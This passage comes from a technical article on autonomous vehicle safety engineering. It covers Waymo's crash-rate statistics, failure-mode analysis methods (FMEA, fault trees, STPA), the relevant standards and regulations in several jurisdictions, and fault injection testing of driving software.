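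In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used this method and two others to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The US traffic fatality rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives the latest rate as 1.10, so the required distances have hardly changed. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to cover the shortest of those distances. A fleet could now cover it much sooner, since Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week.

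| What the driving should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles (2016 calculation) | Miles at 1.10 deaths per 100 million | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death rate no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies | 275 million | 272 million | 1.3 years |
| The death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion | 42 years |
| A death rate 20% below human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion | 54 years |

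A larger improvement is much easier to detect. For a fleet that is better by a fraction *A*, the distance in the last row is proportional to (1 − *A*)/*A*². If the fleet's death rate is half that of human drivers, about 1.1 billion miles would be enough, which would take a little over five years at the current pace. The formula is only approximate for so few deaths.

The benchmark also changes over time. According to NHTSA, the US death rate fell 20%, from 1.38 in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025, a drop as large as the improvement in the last row of the table. The rate is also a national average for all vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads, so it is a crude standard for a taxi in a city.

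Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first row. But the rule of three applies in this form only if nobody died, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths.

The other difficulty is that the software changed over those miles. A rod in its tenth year is still the rod that the factory tested, but an update can change a car's behaviour overnight. If a release stays in use for six weeks (an invented figure) and the fleet drives 24 million miles in that time without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles for that release, which is 11 times the human rate. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which it defends as normal practice in research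 on car safety features, and most of the pooled miles are fairly recent. Pooling gives a good estimate of how the fleet has performed, but applying that estimate to the next release assumes that the update has made nothing important worse.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers have other evidence before a car reaches the road, so what matters is how much the driving adds to it. Suppose a new release either has no serious flaw or has one that kills 5 people per 100 million miles. After 24 million miles without a death, someone who initially put the chance of the flaw at 10% should lower it to about 3%, while someone who started at 50% should lower it only to 23%. The same driving record can therefore support quite different conclusions, depending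 on the prior evidence. The post adds that its author and colleagues have extended the method to changes in the car or its use, but that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### What the crash records show

Injuries and damaged cars are far more common than deaths, and for these Waymo has driven enough miles to compare. The results are good.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the most recent peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's own researchers. It compares Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with police-reported crashes on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%)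 and 91% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76 to 98%). There were also significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common.

Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles, though nobody has peer-reviewed the new figures. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because there were so few of these crashes, statistical uncertainty alone means the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%.

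Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which of the remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. The range for that reduction is about 59 to 75%, counting only the uncertainty from chance. Injury crashes were 81% lower.

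Waymo's claimed safety gains depend heavily on the human benchmark. About a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo adjusts its benchmark upwards. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also varies widely between cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in Phoenix (0.56 per million miles) and San Francisco (0.67), but it claims a 71% reduction in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco because the benchmarks are 1.95 and 6.71. The IIHS study, which counts a broader class of crashes, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that this may simply reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

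Another objection is that the human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. Old cars explain little of the difference in insurance claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), bodily injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles such drivers travel.

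These findings cannot be extended to other companies. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for its competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which lets it include every company that reports crashes to NHTSA. Its results point the same way as the Waymo studies, but the mix of crash types does not measure how often crashes happen.

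Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on ordinary streets in the cities studied, though the exact percentage is less certain.

### Why a good average does not limit a single fault

An overall crash rate is a weighted average of the rates in many situations, and a rare situation has very little weight. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is based on about 182 crashes. Suppose one mile in 10,000 takes a car past a police officer directing traffic by hand, and a fault in this situation causes five more injury crashes. The overall rate rises only to 0.69, which is still 82% lower than that of human drivers. But the five crashes happened in about 27,000 miles, so the rate in this situation is 184 per million miles, nearly 50 times the human average.

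In a mechanical system, if the weakest rod in a batch has an adequate margin against the heaviest load, so do all the others. A fleet's average safety record gives no such assurance about its worst case. Waymo's fleet had a good record and a fault at the same time. It had passed 100 million miles two months before NHTSA's school-bus case in Atlanta. When Waymo announced the recall that followed, its chief safety officer also cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, as Axios reported.

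Waymo's published crash-rate comparison leaves out some faults. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody does not add to the crash rate. The comparison also covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far, so it excludes the cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

### Margins that do transfer

Some parts of the driving task do have a measurable load. For example, the distance a car needs to stop can be treated as the load, and the distance at which it detects a pedestrian as the strength. Suppose the system detects pedestrians at 50 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and the car needs 30 metres to stop, with a standard deviation of 6. The index is 20/10 = 2, and the car stops too late about once in 44 encounters. If the car travels at about 26 mph instead of 39, its average stopping distance halves to 15 metres. With the same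 spread, the index rises to 3.5 and the car stops too late about once in 4,300 encounters. Engineers can calculate this without knowing why detection is sometimes late, as long as they have measured how late it tends to be.

The calculation leaves out pedestrians whom the system never detects or labels as something harmless. If that happens once in 100 encounters, the true failure rate is at least 1%, whatever the index is. Extra distance protects against errors of degree, such as a late detection or a position that is half a metre out. A lower speed protects a little more, because it also makes an impact less severe.

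Sensors that work on different physical principles restore some of the benefit of redundancy. Fog that blinds a camera barely affects radar, so the shared fraction *c* should be smaller for a camera and a radar than for two cameras. It won't be zero, since mud can cover both sensors and a power fault can switch both off. If a single trained network combines their readings, its blind spots remain a shared cause of failure however many sensors feed it.

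For small changes to an image, there is even a direct equivalent of a margin. A certificate of robustness is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the network's answer. One common technique, randomised smoothing, has the network classify many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most frequent answer. If that answer wins a share *p* of the copies and the noise has a standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image stays below

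*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, *R* is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A total change of 0.64 spread evenly over 150,528 values changes each by less than half a brightness level out of 255. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value by 0.5 produces a total change of about 17, far more than the certificate covers. Rain, glare and a different viewing angle change an image much more than that. The certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct, so a network can have a large *R* for a scene it wrongly classifies as an empty road.

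Conformal prediction puts a margin round the output instead. Suppose a network predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The engineers

1. set aside 999 recorded cases that the network did not train on;
2. measure how far each prediction was from the pedestrian's actual position;
3. sort the errors and take the 990th smallest, say 1.8 metres;
4. have the planner treat every pedestrian as being anywhere within 1.8 metres of the predicted point.

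On average over such calibrations, the circle will contain the pedestrian at least 99% of the time. If the new case is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. The argument works for any network, however badly designed, because a poor predictor gets a larger circle. The errors also don't have to follow a bell curve, so the argument relies on weaker assumptions than the calculation for the steel rods.

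The guarantee requires the new case to resemble the recorded ones, and distribution shift breaks that condition. If the 999 cases come from dry weather, the guarantee does not cover snow. Frames from the same drive are also poor substitutes for separate cases, since a thousand images of one pedestrian contain little more information than a few. Even when the data match, the 99% is an average, so it can hide poor results in glare, as an overall calibration figure can.

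Engineers can calibrate separately for glare, rain and darkness to obtain a guarantee for each, but they need enough examples of every condition. With 999 examples of a condition, they can claim at most 99.9% reliability in it, and a claim of one error in a million requires about a million examples. The car also has to recognise which condition it is in, and Tesla's visibility detector failed to do this in several of the crashes that NHTSA reviewed.

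## What a failure-mode analysis should cover

Engineers can calibrate a network separately for glare or snow only if somebody has thought of those conditions beforehand. Failure-mode analysis is a systematic way to anticipate such problems, in which engineers list how a system can fail, what each failure would do, and how to prevent or detect it. The US military developed the best-known method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in the late 1940s, and the car industry still uses it routinely.

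### A failed sensor and a misread scene

An FMEA is a table with a row for each way in which a part can fail. The row gives the failure mode, its effect on the vehicle, its likely cause, and the controls that prevent or catch it. The engineers then rate severity (*S*), occurrence (*O*) and detection (*D*) from 1 to 10. A 10 for detection means that the existing controls would almost certainly miss the failure. The product of the ratings is the risk priority number,

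RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*.

Here are two such rows side by side, with invented ratings.

| | Brake-pressure sensor | Perception network |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Always reads zero | Labels a person carrying a mattress as a stationary object |
| Effect | Brakes apply too hard and the wheels may skid | Anything from no effect to a fatal collision |
| Cause | Corroded connector | Few such people in the training data |
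| Controls | Second sensor; self-test at every start | Lidar; monitor for unusual scenes |
| Severity | 8 | 10 |
| Occurrence | 3 | Between 2 and 6 |
| Detection | 2 | Between 4 and 10 |
| RPN | 48 | Between 80 and 600 |

The engineers can support every rating for the sensor with evidence. The supplier knows from returned parts how often connectors corrode, and a test bench shows what the brakes do when the reading drops to zero. A technician can unplug the sensor a hundred times and count how often the self-test catches it. If the risk priority number (RPN) is too high, a sealed connector will lower the occurrence rating.

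Even the severity of the network's misreadings is hard to rate. Mislabelling a person does no harm if she stays on the pavement, but it may be fatal if she steps into the lane. Engineers usually rate the worst credible effect, so almost every misreading scores 10 and the rating no longer helps them decide which to tackle first.

Occurrence is harder to rate, because it combines two unknown rates:

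misreadings per mile = encounters per mile × P(misreading | encounter).

Suppose the engineers guess that a car meets such a person somewhere between once in 10,000 miles and once in a million, and that the network gets between 1% and 50% of these encounters wrong. The misreading rate could then be anywhere from one in 20,000 miles to one in 100 million. That rate depends as much on the streets as on the network, and would rise sharply in a student district at the end of term. The detection rating is also uncertain, because the monitor may share the network's blind spot, so its success on other unusual scenes is poor evidence about this one. A company that acts on every RPN above 100 could use this row to justify either doing nothing or halting the launch.

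Deciding which rows to write is also hard. A pressure sensor can read zero, stick, drift or respond late, and an experienced engineer can list its failure modes in an afternoon. But a neural network can mistake almost any object for another, in any light. The entry "misreads the scene" is too vague to act on, and a table with a separate row for each scene would never be finished.

The RPN is flawed even for hardware because it multiplies ratings that are ranks, not quantities. Ratings of 10, 2 and 5 multiply to 100, and so do 4, 5 and 5, although a severity of 10 means somebody may die and a 4 is little more than a nuisance. In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaces the product with a priority table in which severity counts most. The handbook also has a supplement for faults that arise on the road, in which engineers rate how reliably the vehicle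 detects the fault and reaches a safe state. The supplement suits driverless cars better, but engineers still need to know how often a monitor misses a fault.

### Fault trees

An FMEA works upwards from a part to its effects. A fault tree works downwards, from an unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Take the event "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". It happens if the planner sends no brake command *or* the brakes do not carry the command out. The brakes fail only if the main circuit *and* the backup both fail. For rare, independent causes, engineers add the probabilities at an "or" and multiply them at an "and":

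P(no braking) ≈ P(no command) + P(main fails) × P(backup fails).

Suppose the chances of failure per encounter are 1 in 100,000 for a missing command, 1 in 10,000 for the main brake circuit and 1 in 1,000 for the backup. The chance of both circuits failing is then 1 in 10 million, and the missing command accounts for 99% of the total. The engineers have good data for the brakes, but the total depends almost entirely on a guess about the driving software. Multiplying the two brake figures also assumes that the circuits fail independently, which is wrong for any redundant channels that share a cause of failure.

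Fault trees are still useful for finding combinations of conditions that cause an event. A minimal cut set is a set of conditions that together cause the event, but would not if any one were missing. The four conditions in Waymo's utility-pole recall form such a set, and removing any of them would have prevented the collision.

### Standards for different causes of harm

Several standards guide manufacturers on which causes to analyse. ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard on its severity (1 to 3), on how common the relevant driving situation is (exposure, 1 to 4), and on how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm (controllability, 1 to 3). The standard's classification table amounts to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 puts the hazard in the strictest class, automotive safety integrity level (ASIL)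 D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A.

Controllability usually gets the worst rating for a driverless car because nobody is at the wheel to compensate for a fault. Sudden loss of braking in town would score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. For a class D hazard, the target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers functional insufficiencies, such as a detector's failure to recognise the person with the mattress. The standard addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) and sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A pickup truck towed backwards was probably an unknown hazard to Waymo until one of its cars hit one. The collision made it a known hazard with an identifiable triggering condition, so Waymo could correct the software and test the correction. Developers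 can't correct hazards they don't know about, so they have to search for them by varying their tests and studying what happens on the road, and they have no test for how many remain.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) deals with AI components in road vehicles. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, and concentrates on machine learning without going into the details of deep neural networks. One chapter gives datasets their own life cycle, including a safety analysis. An engineer doing this analysis can list the ways a dataset could be faulty, much as an FMEA does for a part. For example, the labellers may have drawn the box round the mattress and left out the person, or every picture of people moving house may have been taken in summer. Another chapter deals with field data and includes retraining and renewed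 approval among the countermeasures. The document is a Publicly Available Specification, a provisional form of standard, and ISO already lists its first edition as due for revision.

UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The evidence in a single safety case can include an FMEA, a simulation result and a crash rate. The standard is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, but UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) also covers human contributions to safety, such as maintenance. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included extensive lists of prompts, and a developer who cannot answer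 one has found a gap in the safety case. The third edition added lorries in March 2023 and was still the latest in mid-2026.

### Analysing the command to stay stopped

The school-bus fault of 2025 does not fit easily into an FMEA, because Waymo did not report that any part had stopped working. Nancy Leveson, who co-designed the experiment on separately written programs, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for problems of this kind. STPA treats safety as a matter of control and looks for commands that would be unsafe even if every part did its job. The analysts

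1. name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them;
2. draw the control structure, which shows who or what can give each command and what information comes back;
3. examine each command for ways in which it could be unsafe;
4. work out how each unsafe command could arise, and write constraints to rule it out.

In the school bus example, the loss is an injured child and the hazard is a car that passes the bus while the bus's signals are active. The planner gives the command "stay stopped". It relies on perception for the state of the lights and stop arm, on prediction for what the bus will do next, and sometimes on a remote assistant.

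| What the planner does with "stay stopped" | How this could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Does not give the command | A lorry hides the stop arm, and the car drives past the bus |
| Gives it wrongly | The car stops on a fast road for a parked bus with its signals off, and a vehicle hits it from behind |
| Gives it too early or too late | Too early, the car stops on a railway crossing; too late, it stops where the children cross |
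| Ends it too soon or keeps it up too long | Too soon, the car drives on while children are crossing; too long, it blocks the street after the bus has left |

The 2025 fault is a case of ending the command too soon, so an analyst would next list everything that could end it. Perception may report that the signals are off. The courtesy feature may ask the car to make way, a remote assistant may give permission, or a police officer may wave the car on. Only the report from perception is direct evidence about the signals, which suggests this constraint:

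*Once the car has stopped for a school bus, it may move only after the estimated probability that the signals are active has stayed below a small value ε for several seconds.*

The constraint does not use the estimate of whether the car is in somebody's way, so an error in that estimate cannot release the car from it. To check this, engineers could send the planner a false message that the car was blocking the bus and see whether the car moved. The courtesy feature was older than the August 2025 release, so such a test might have revealed the wrong priority before the new prediction method exposed it on the road.

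According to its filing with NHTSA, Waymo's remedy prevents the car from prioritising making way over staying stopped. The constraint is broader than this remedy because it also applies when a remote assistant wrongly answers "No", as happened in Austin. In the earlier calculation, there was still a 28% chance that the signals were active after such an answer, far above any sensible ε.

The constraint needs exceptions, for example when a police officer directs the car to move or an ambulance cannot get past, and every exception is another way for the command to end too soon. It also does not help if the car never detected the bus.

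This is much easier with hindsight. If a driving system has 40 commands like this one, and analysts consider four ways for each to go wrong in 50 situations, they have 8,000 combinations to examine. A false estimate of blocking a school bus is one of them. The analysts also have to know that a feature for ordinary traffic applies to stopped school buses. Waymo's filing does not mention which analyses the company did before the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers overlooked this combination or considered it and thought it unlikely.

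### What published analyses found and missed

In 2017, Asim Abdulkhaleq, Stefan Wagner and colleagues published one of the larger STPA studies, on a fully automated vehicle project at the German supplier Continental. They identified 24 kinds of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe commands and 129 scenarios that could lead to them. The analysis helped them derive detailed safety constraints for the vehicle's architecture. An architecture diagram shows a neural network as a single box, so the study could not establish how often a trained network would misread a scene.

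In 2019, Rick Salay, Matt Angus and Krzysztof Czarnecki adapted FMEA to perception by treating each misclassification as a failure mode and assessing its risk from its effect on the car's driving. This partly solves the severity problem, because mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian may change the car's braking very little, while mistaking the cyclist for road surface removes the reason to brake. They demonstrated the method on a network trained with Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The method covers only classification errors, so it would not reveal a wrong priority between two goals.

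Conrad and Schildbach's ISO 21448 analysis of their motorway planner assumed a complete list of objects, so it did not cover a pedestrian missing from the list. Each of these studies is useful within its scope, but in the Tempe crash and the school-bus recall, the problems arose from how one stage responded to another.

Evidence is mixed on whether STPA finds hazards that FMEA misses, as its supporters often argue. Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to the same forward-collision-avoidance system and reported similar results in 2019. That system is much simpler than a robotaxi and has fewer goals that can conflict, so the comparison may understate the benefit of STPA for driverless cars. The most informative test would be a complete FMEA or STPA of a learned driving system in commercial service, but no company appears to have published one.

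### A coverage list

The faults described so far suggest twelve areas that an analysis of an automated vehicle should cover, whichever method the engineers use.

| Area | Question to answer | Case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and computing | If this part stops, sticks or gives poor data, how soon does the car detect it, and what can it still do safely? | Teslas in glare and dust |
| Training data and labels | Which situations in the ODD are rare, missing or wrongly labelled in the data? | A research model that avoided roadworks only when they had cones |
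| Perception | What does the car do about an object that it cannot classify or keeps reclassifying? | Uber's crash in Tempe |
| Prediction | What happens if something moves in a way that its class or heading does not suggest? | The pickup truck towed backwards |
| Conflicts between goals | Which goal wins, and is that still right if the estimates behind it are wrong? | Courtesy to a stopped school bus |
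| Monitors | Which failures of the controller would the monitor also miss? | Tesla's visibility detector |
| Fallback | Where is stopping dangerous, and what information does a safe stop need? | A simulated car that stopped in the oncoming lane |
| Remote staff | What does the car do if the answer is wrong, late or missing? | The "No" from a remote assistant about the Austin school bus |
| Leaving the ODD | Can the car recognise that it is about to leave its approved conditions while it still has room to stop? | The flooded road in San Antonio |
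| Fleet-wide causes | What single event could make many cars fail or stop at once? | San Francisco's power cut |
| Updates | Which decisions in unchanged software depended on the part that changed? | Waymo's release of August 2025 |
| Behaviour after a crash | What must the car establish before it moves again? | Cruise's collision in San Francisco |

The analysis should also consider the questions in combination. The school-bus fault involved prediction, conflicting goals and an update, so a team that examined only one of these areas could have found nothing wrong. Twelve areas make 66 pairs, which a team can work through in a few weeks if it keeps each discussion short. There are 220 combinations of three, so engineers need to choose which to examine, perhaps starting with those that involve areas the latest release changed.

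Engineers can verify some of the answers directly, for example by unplugging a camera or cutting the connection to the remote staff and watching what the car does. Answers about training data and monitors are usually estimates, and the analysis should record what each estimate is based on so that engineers know when to revise it. For example, the claim that a monitor catches 90% of failures is of little use without the weather conditions and types of failure it applies to.

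### Hazards nobody has listed

One objection to failure-mode analysis is that no list of hazards on an open road can be complete. A brake system has a fixed number of parts, but a street may contain a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards, a wall painted to look like a road, or something nobody has seen before. An analysis with thousands of rows may also make a company overconfident, because its length shows how much work the engineers did but not how much they missed.

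Engineers can at least estimate how often they will be surprised. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the number of kinds of event seen exactly once:

P(next event is of a new kind) ≈ kinds seen once / total events.

Suppose a fleet has logged 2,000 unusual events in 50 weeks, and 60 kinds of event have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 60/2,000, or 3%. At 40 events a week, that is about one new kind a week. The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix, so it is of little use when the service opens in a snowy city. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the new events will be.

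Supporters of safety cases reply that the analysis does not have to be complete on the first day if the company keeps checking it against what happens on the road. UL 4600 calls the measurements used for these checks "safety performance indicators". A safety case might claim, for example, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one in 100,000 active school buses. If the fleet encounters 3,000 of these buses a week (an invented figure), it should average at most 0.03 illegal passes a week. Two illegal passes in the same week should happen by chance less than once in 2,000 weeks. If that happens, the claim is almost certainly wrong, and the company can act before anybody is hurt.

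Waymo's filing shows that this kind of monitoring can work. In October 2025, engineers looking into an increased rate of illegal passes identified the behaviour, and on 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee approved the urgent update. But eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last car's update, and for most of that time cars with the fault kept carrying passengers past school buses. The monitoring also depended on software or people recognising illegal passes. If a car never detects a stop arm, its own records may show an uneventful trip.

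A safety case can also merely confirm what its writers already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case and criticised a widespread assumption among those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The developer of a driverless car has a commercial reason to conclude that the car is safe, so an independent reviewer who looks for evidence against that conclusion is more useful than extra pages of argument.

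Listing hazards cannot prove a vehicle safe, but this objection is a weaker argument against making the list, because several of the faults in the table were foreseeable. Uber's operators had already encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks, and floods and school buses are ordinary in the cities where Waymo drives.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed requirements for the analysis itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers functional safety (malfunctions) and operational safety (functional insufficiencies, disturbances such as fog, and foreseeable mistakes by people). Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and the provisional version of ISO 21448. The manufacturer must work from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards,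 and may use FMEA, fault trees, STPA or a similar method.

The regulation requires the analysis to cover eight items, including failures and the system's response to them, misinterpretation of the surroundings, the decision-making process, mistakes by remote operators, loss of connectivity and lack of maintenance. The list also includes cyberattacks and deliberate tampering, which are not among the twelve areas in the table. It does not explicitly mention training data or causes that affect a whole fleet.

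Two EU requirements are especially relevant to the faults described here. A manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It therefore could not use a good average crash rate to excuse a fault near school buses, if the scenarios include them. The system must also avoid disrupting traffic but give the highest priority to protecting human life. In principle, this settles the conflict between traffic flow and safety that Waymo's cars resolved wrongly.

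The EU's rule for behaviour after a crash is less convincing. The vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition, and may resume normal operation only after a self-check or a human operator confirms that it is in a safe state. Cruise's car was pulling over to reach that condition when it dragged the pedestrian, and a self-check that looked only for broken parts would have found nothing wrong.

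Approval authorities spot-check the analysis to see whether the safety argument is understandable, logical and actually implemented, and then run their own tests. They also audit the manufacturer's safety management system, which covers its processes and staff training. The certificate for this system lasts at most three years. Each vehicle must record its requests to remote operators, their replies and the software version in use. Numbers are still small because the special scheme for driverless vehicles allows only 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that limit, but only for automated parking at up to 30 km/h.

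The United Nations vehicle forum adopted worldwide rules in June 2026, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both require a safety management system and a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, monitor it in service, and report significant safety events. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. This lets manufacturers choose their methods, but the result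 depends heavily on how well the authorities can judge an argument.

Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them do. The estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), that the rules would enter into force in about a month, was therefore too early for this regulation. China is preparing a national regulation based on the template, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

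Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is due to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Ministers will use a statement of safety principles to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on a draft of ten principles in June, which closed on 9 September. Until the Act is fully in operation, companies can run driverless pilots under a separate scheme. Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* explains that operators must maintain a safety case covering the system's limitations, operational risks, remote supervision, software updates and cybersecurity, and must keep showing that the service is safe throughout the pilot.

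The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, as Inside Global Tech notes, and none appears to have taken effect by the start of December. In January the government published the draft UN template for comment, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked, among other things, how the US position on it could relate to future domestic action. States can set conditions for their own permits, as California does, but no federal rule requires a company to submit an FMEA, an STPA or a safety case before it puts a driverless car on the road. A company must report a defect only once it has determined that one exists. Waymo left the cause field blank on both its school-bus and flood forms.

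## Finding failures by injecting faults and searching simulations

A failure-mode analysis predicts what a vehicle will do when something goes wrong. Engineers can test many of these predictions by causing the fault on purpose. They usually do this in a simulator, where they can repeat the same traffic exactly and nobody gets hurt. They can also have a program search for failures that the analysis didn't include.

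### Following an injected error

Fault injection works by comparing two runs of the same software. The engineers

1. run the driving software through a simulated scenario without interference and record what it computes;
2. choose a fault, which means a place in the system, a moment and a wrong value;
3. repeat the scenario with the fault;
4. follow the error from stage to stage until it disappears or changes how the car moves.

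An injected fault might be a frozen camera image, a lost message between two modules, a late braking command, or a flipped bit in memory.

Many errors fade before they affect how the vehicle drives. In the simple tracking filter described earlier, with a weight *K* of 0.2, a single measurement that puts the vehicle ahead 10 metres too far away moves the estimate by 2 metres. After ten correct measurements, the remaining error is about 20 centimetres. If ten measurements in a row are 10 metres out, the error grows to almost 9 metres. A brief fault may therefore do no harm where a lasting one causes a crash.

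### Silent data corruption

A timer can miss a computing fault that changes a number without stopping the program. If a computer stores a distance of 40 metres as a standard 32-bit number, flipping the last bit changes the distance by about four thousandths of a millimetre. Flipping one bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, changes the distance to 80 metres, and flipping another changes it to almost zero. The program keeps running in all three cases because each result is a valid number.

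Engineers call it silent data corruption when hardware produces a wrong result and gives no sign of it. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from faults that have no effect, those that the hardware corrects, and those that it detects but cannot correct. Cosmic radiation can cause a one-off bit flip. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that hidden manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and aggressive voltage settings can cause recurring errors. Memory with error-correcting codes usually repairs one flipped bit in a word and detects two, but the codes do not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

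Tung and colleagues studied such errors by simulating permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) while it ran 63 small programs. About 51% of the corrupted values were zeros, and 48% were other ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1% were infinities or the special code for "not a number", so a check for impossible values would miss nearly all of them. Where bits had flipped, fewer than 40% of the values had just one wrong bit, although many injection tools flip only one or two. A car's processor may have a different mix of errors, but these results suggest the usual injected faults are not very realistic.

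### Random faults and selected faults

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) presented *AVFI*, an early tool for injecting faults into a complete driving system. It can corrupt sensor data, hardware, the timing of messages, and the parameters of the neural network itself. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on a network that had learned to drive by imitation. They measured how often the car completed its route in time, how many traffic violations and accidents it had per kilometre, and how long after the fault a violation occurred. In these preliminary tests, violations rose significantly when the network's commands reached the car late. The longest delay was 30 frames, or two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

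The same group worked with NVIDIA on a second tool, DriveFI. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) applied it to two industrial systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They first injected 2,400 random bit flips into DriveAV's GPU calculations. None endangered the simulated car, though about 1.9% silently changed a command to the steering, throttle or brakes, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang.

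About 5,000 random injections over several weeks of testing caused no safety hazard in either system. The software replaced its wrong outputs within a fraction of a second, filters smoothed out brief errors, and in most scenes the car had enough room for a small mistake. DriveAV also had a separate network for finding free road space, which protected the car when the main software misclassified an obstacle. Longer faults occasionally caused a hazard. In one run, a fault held the throttle at maximum for 30 consecutive frames, which left the car too little time to recover.

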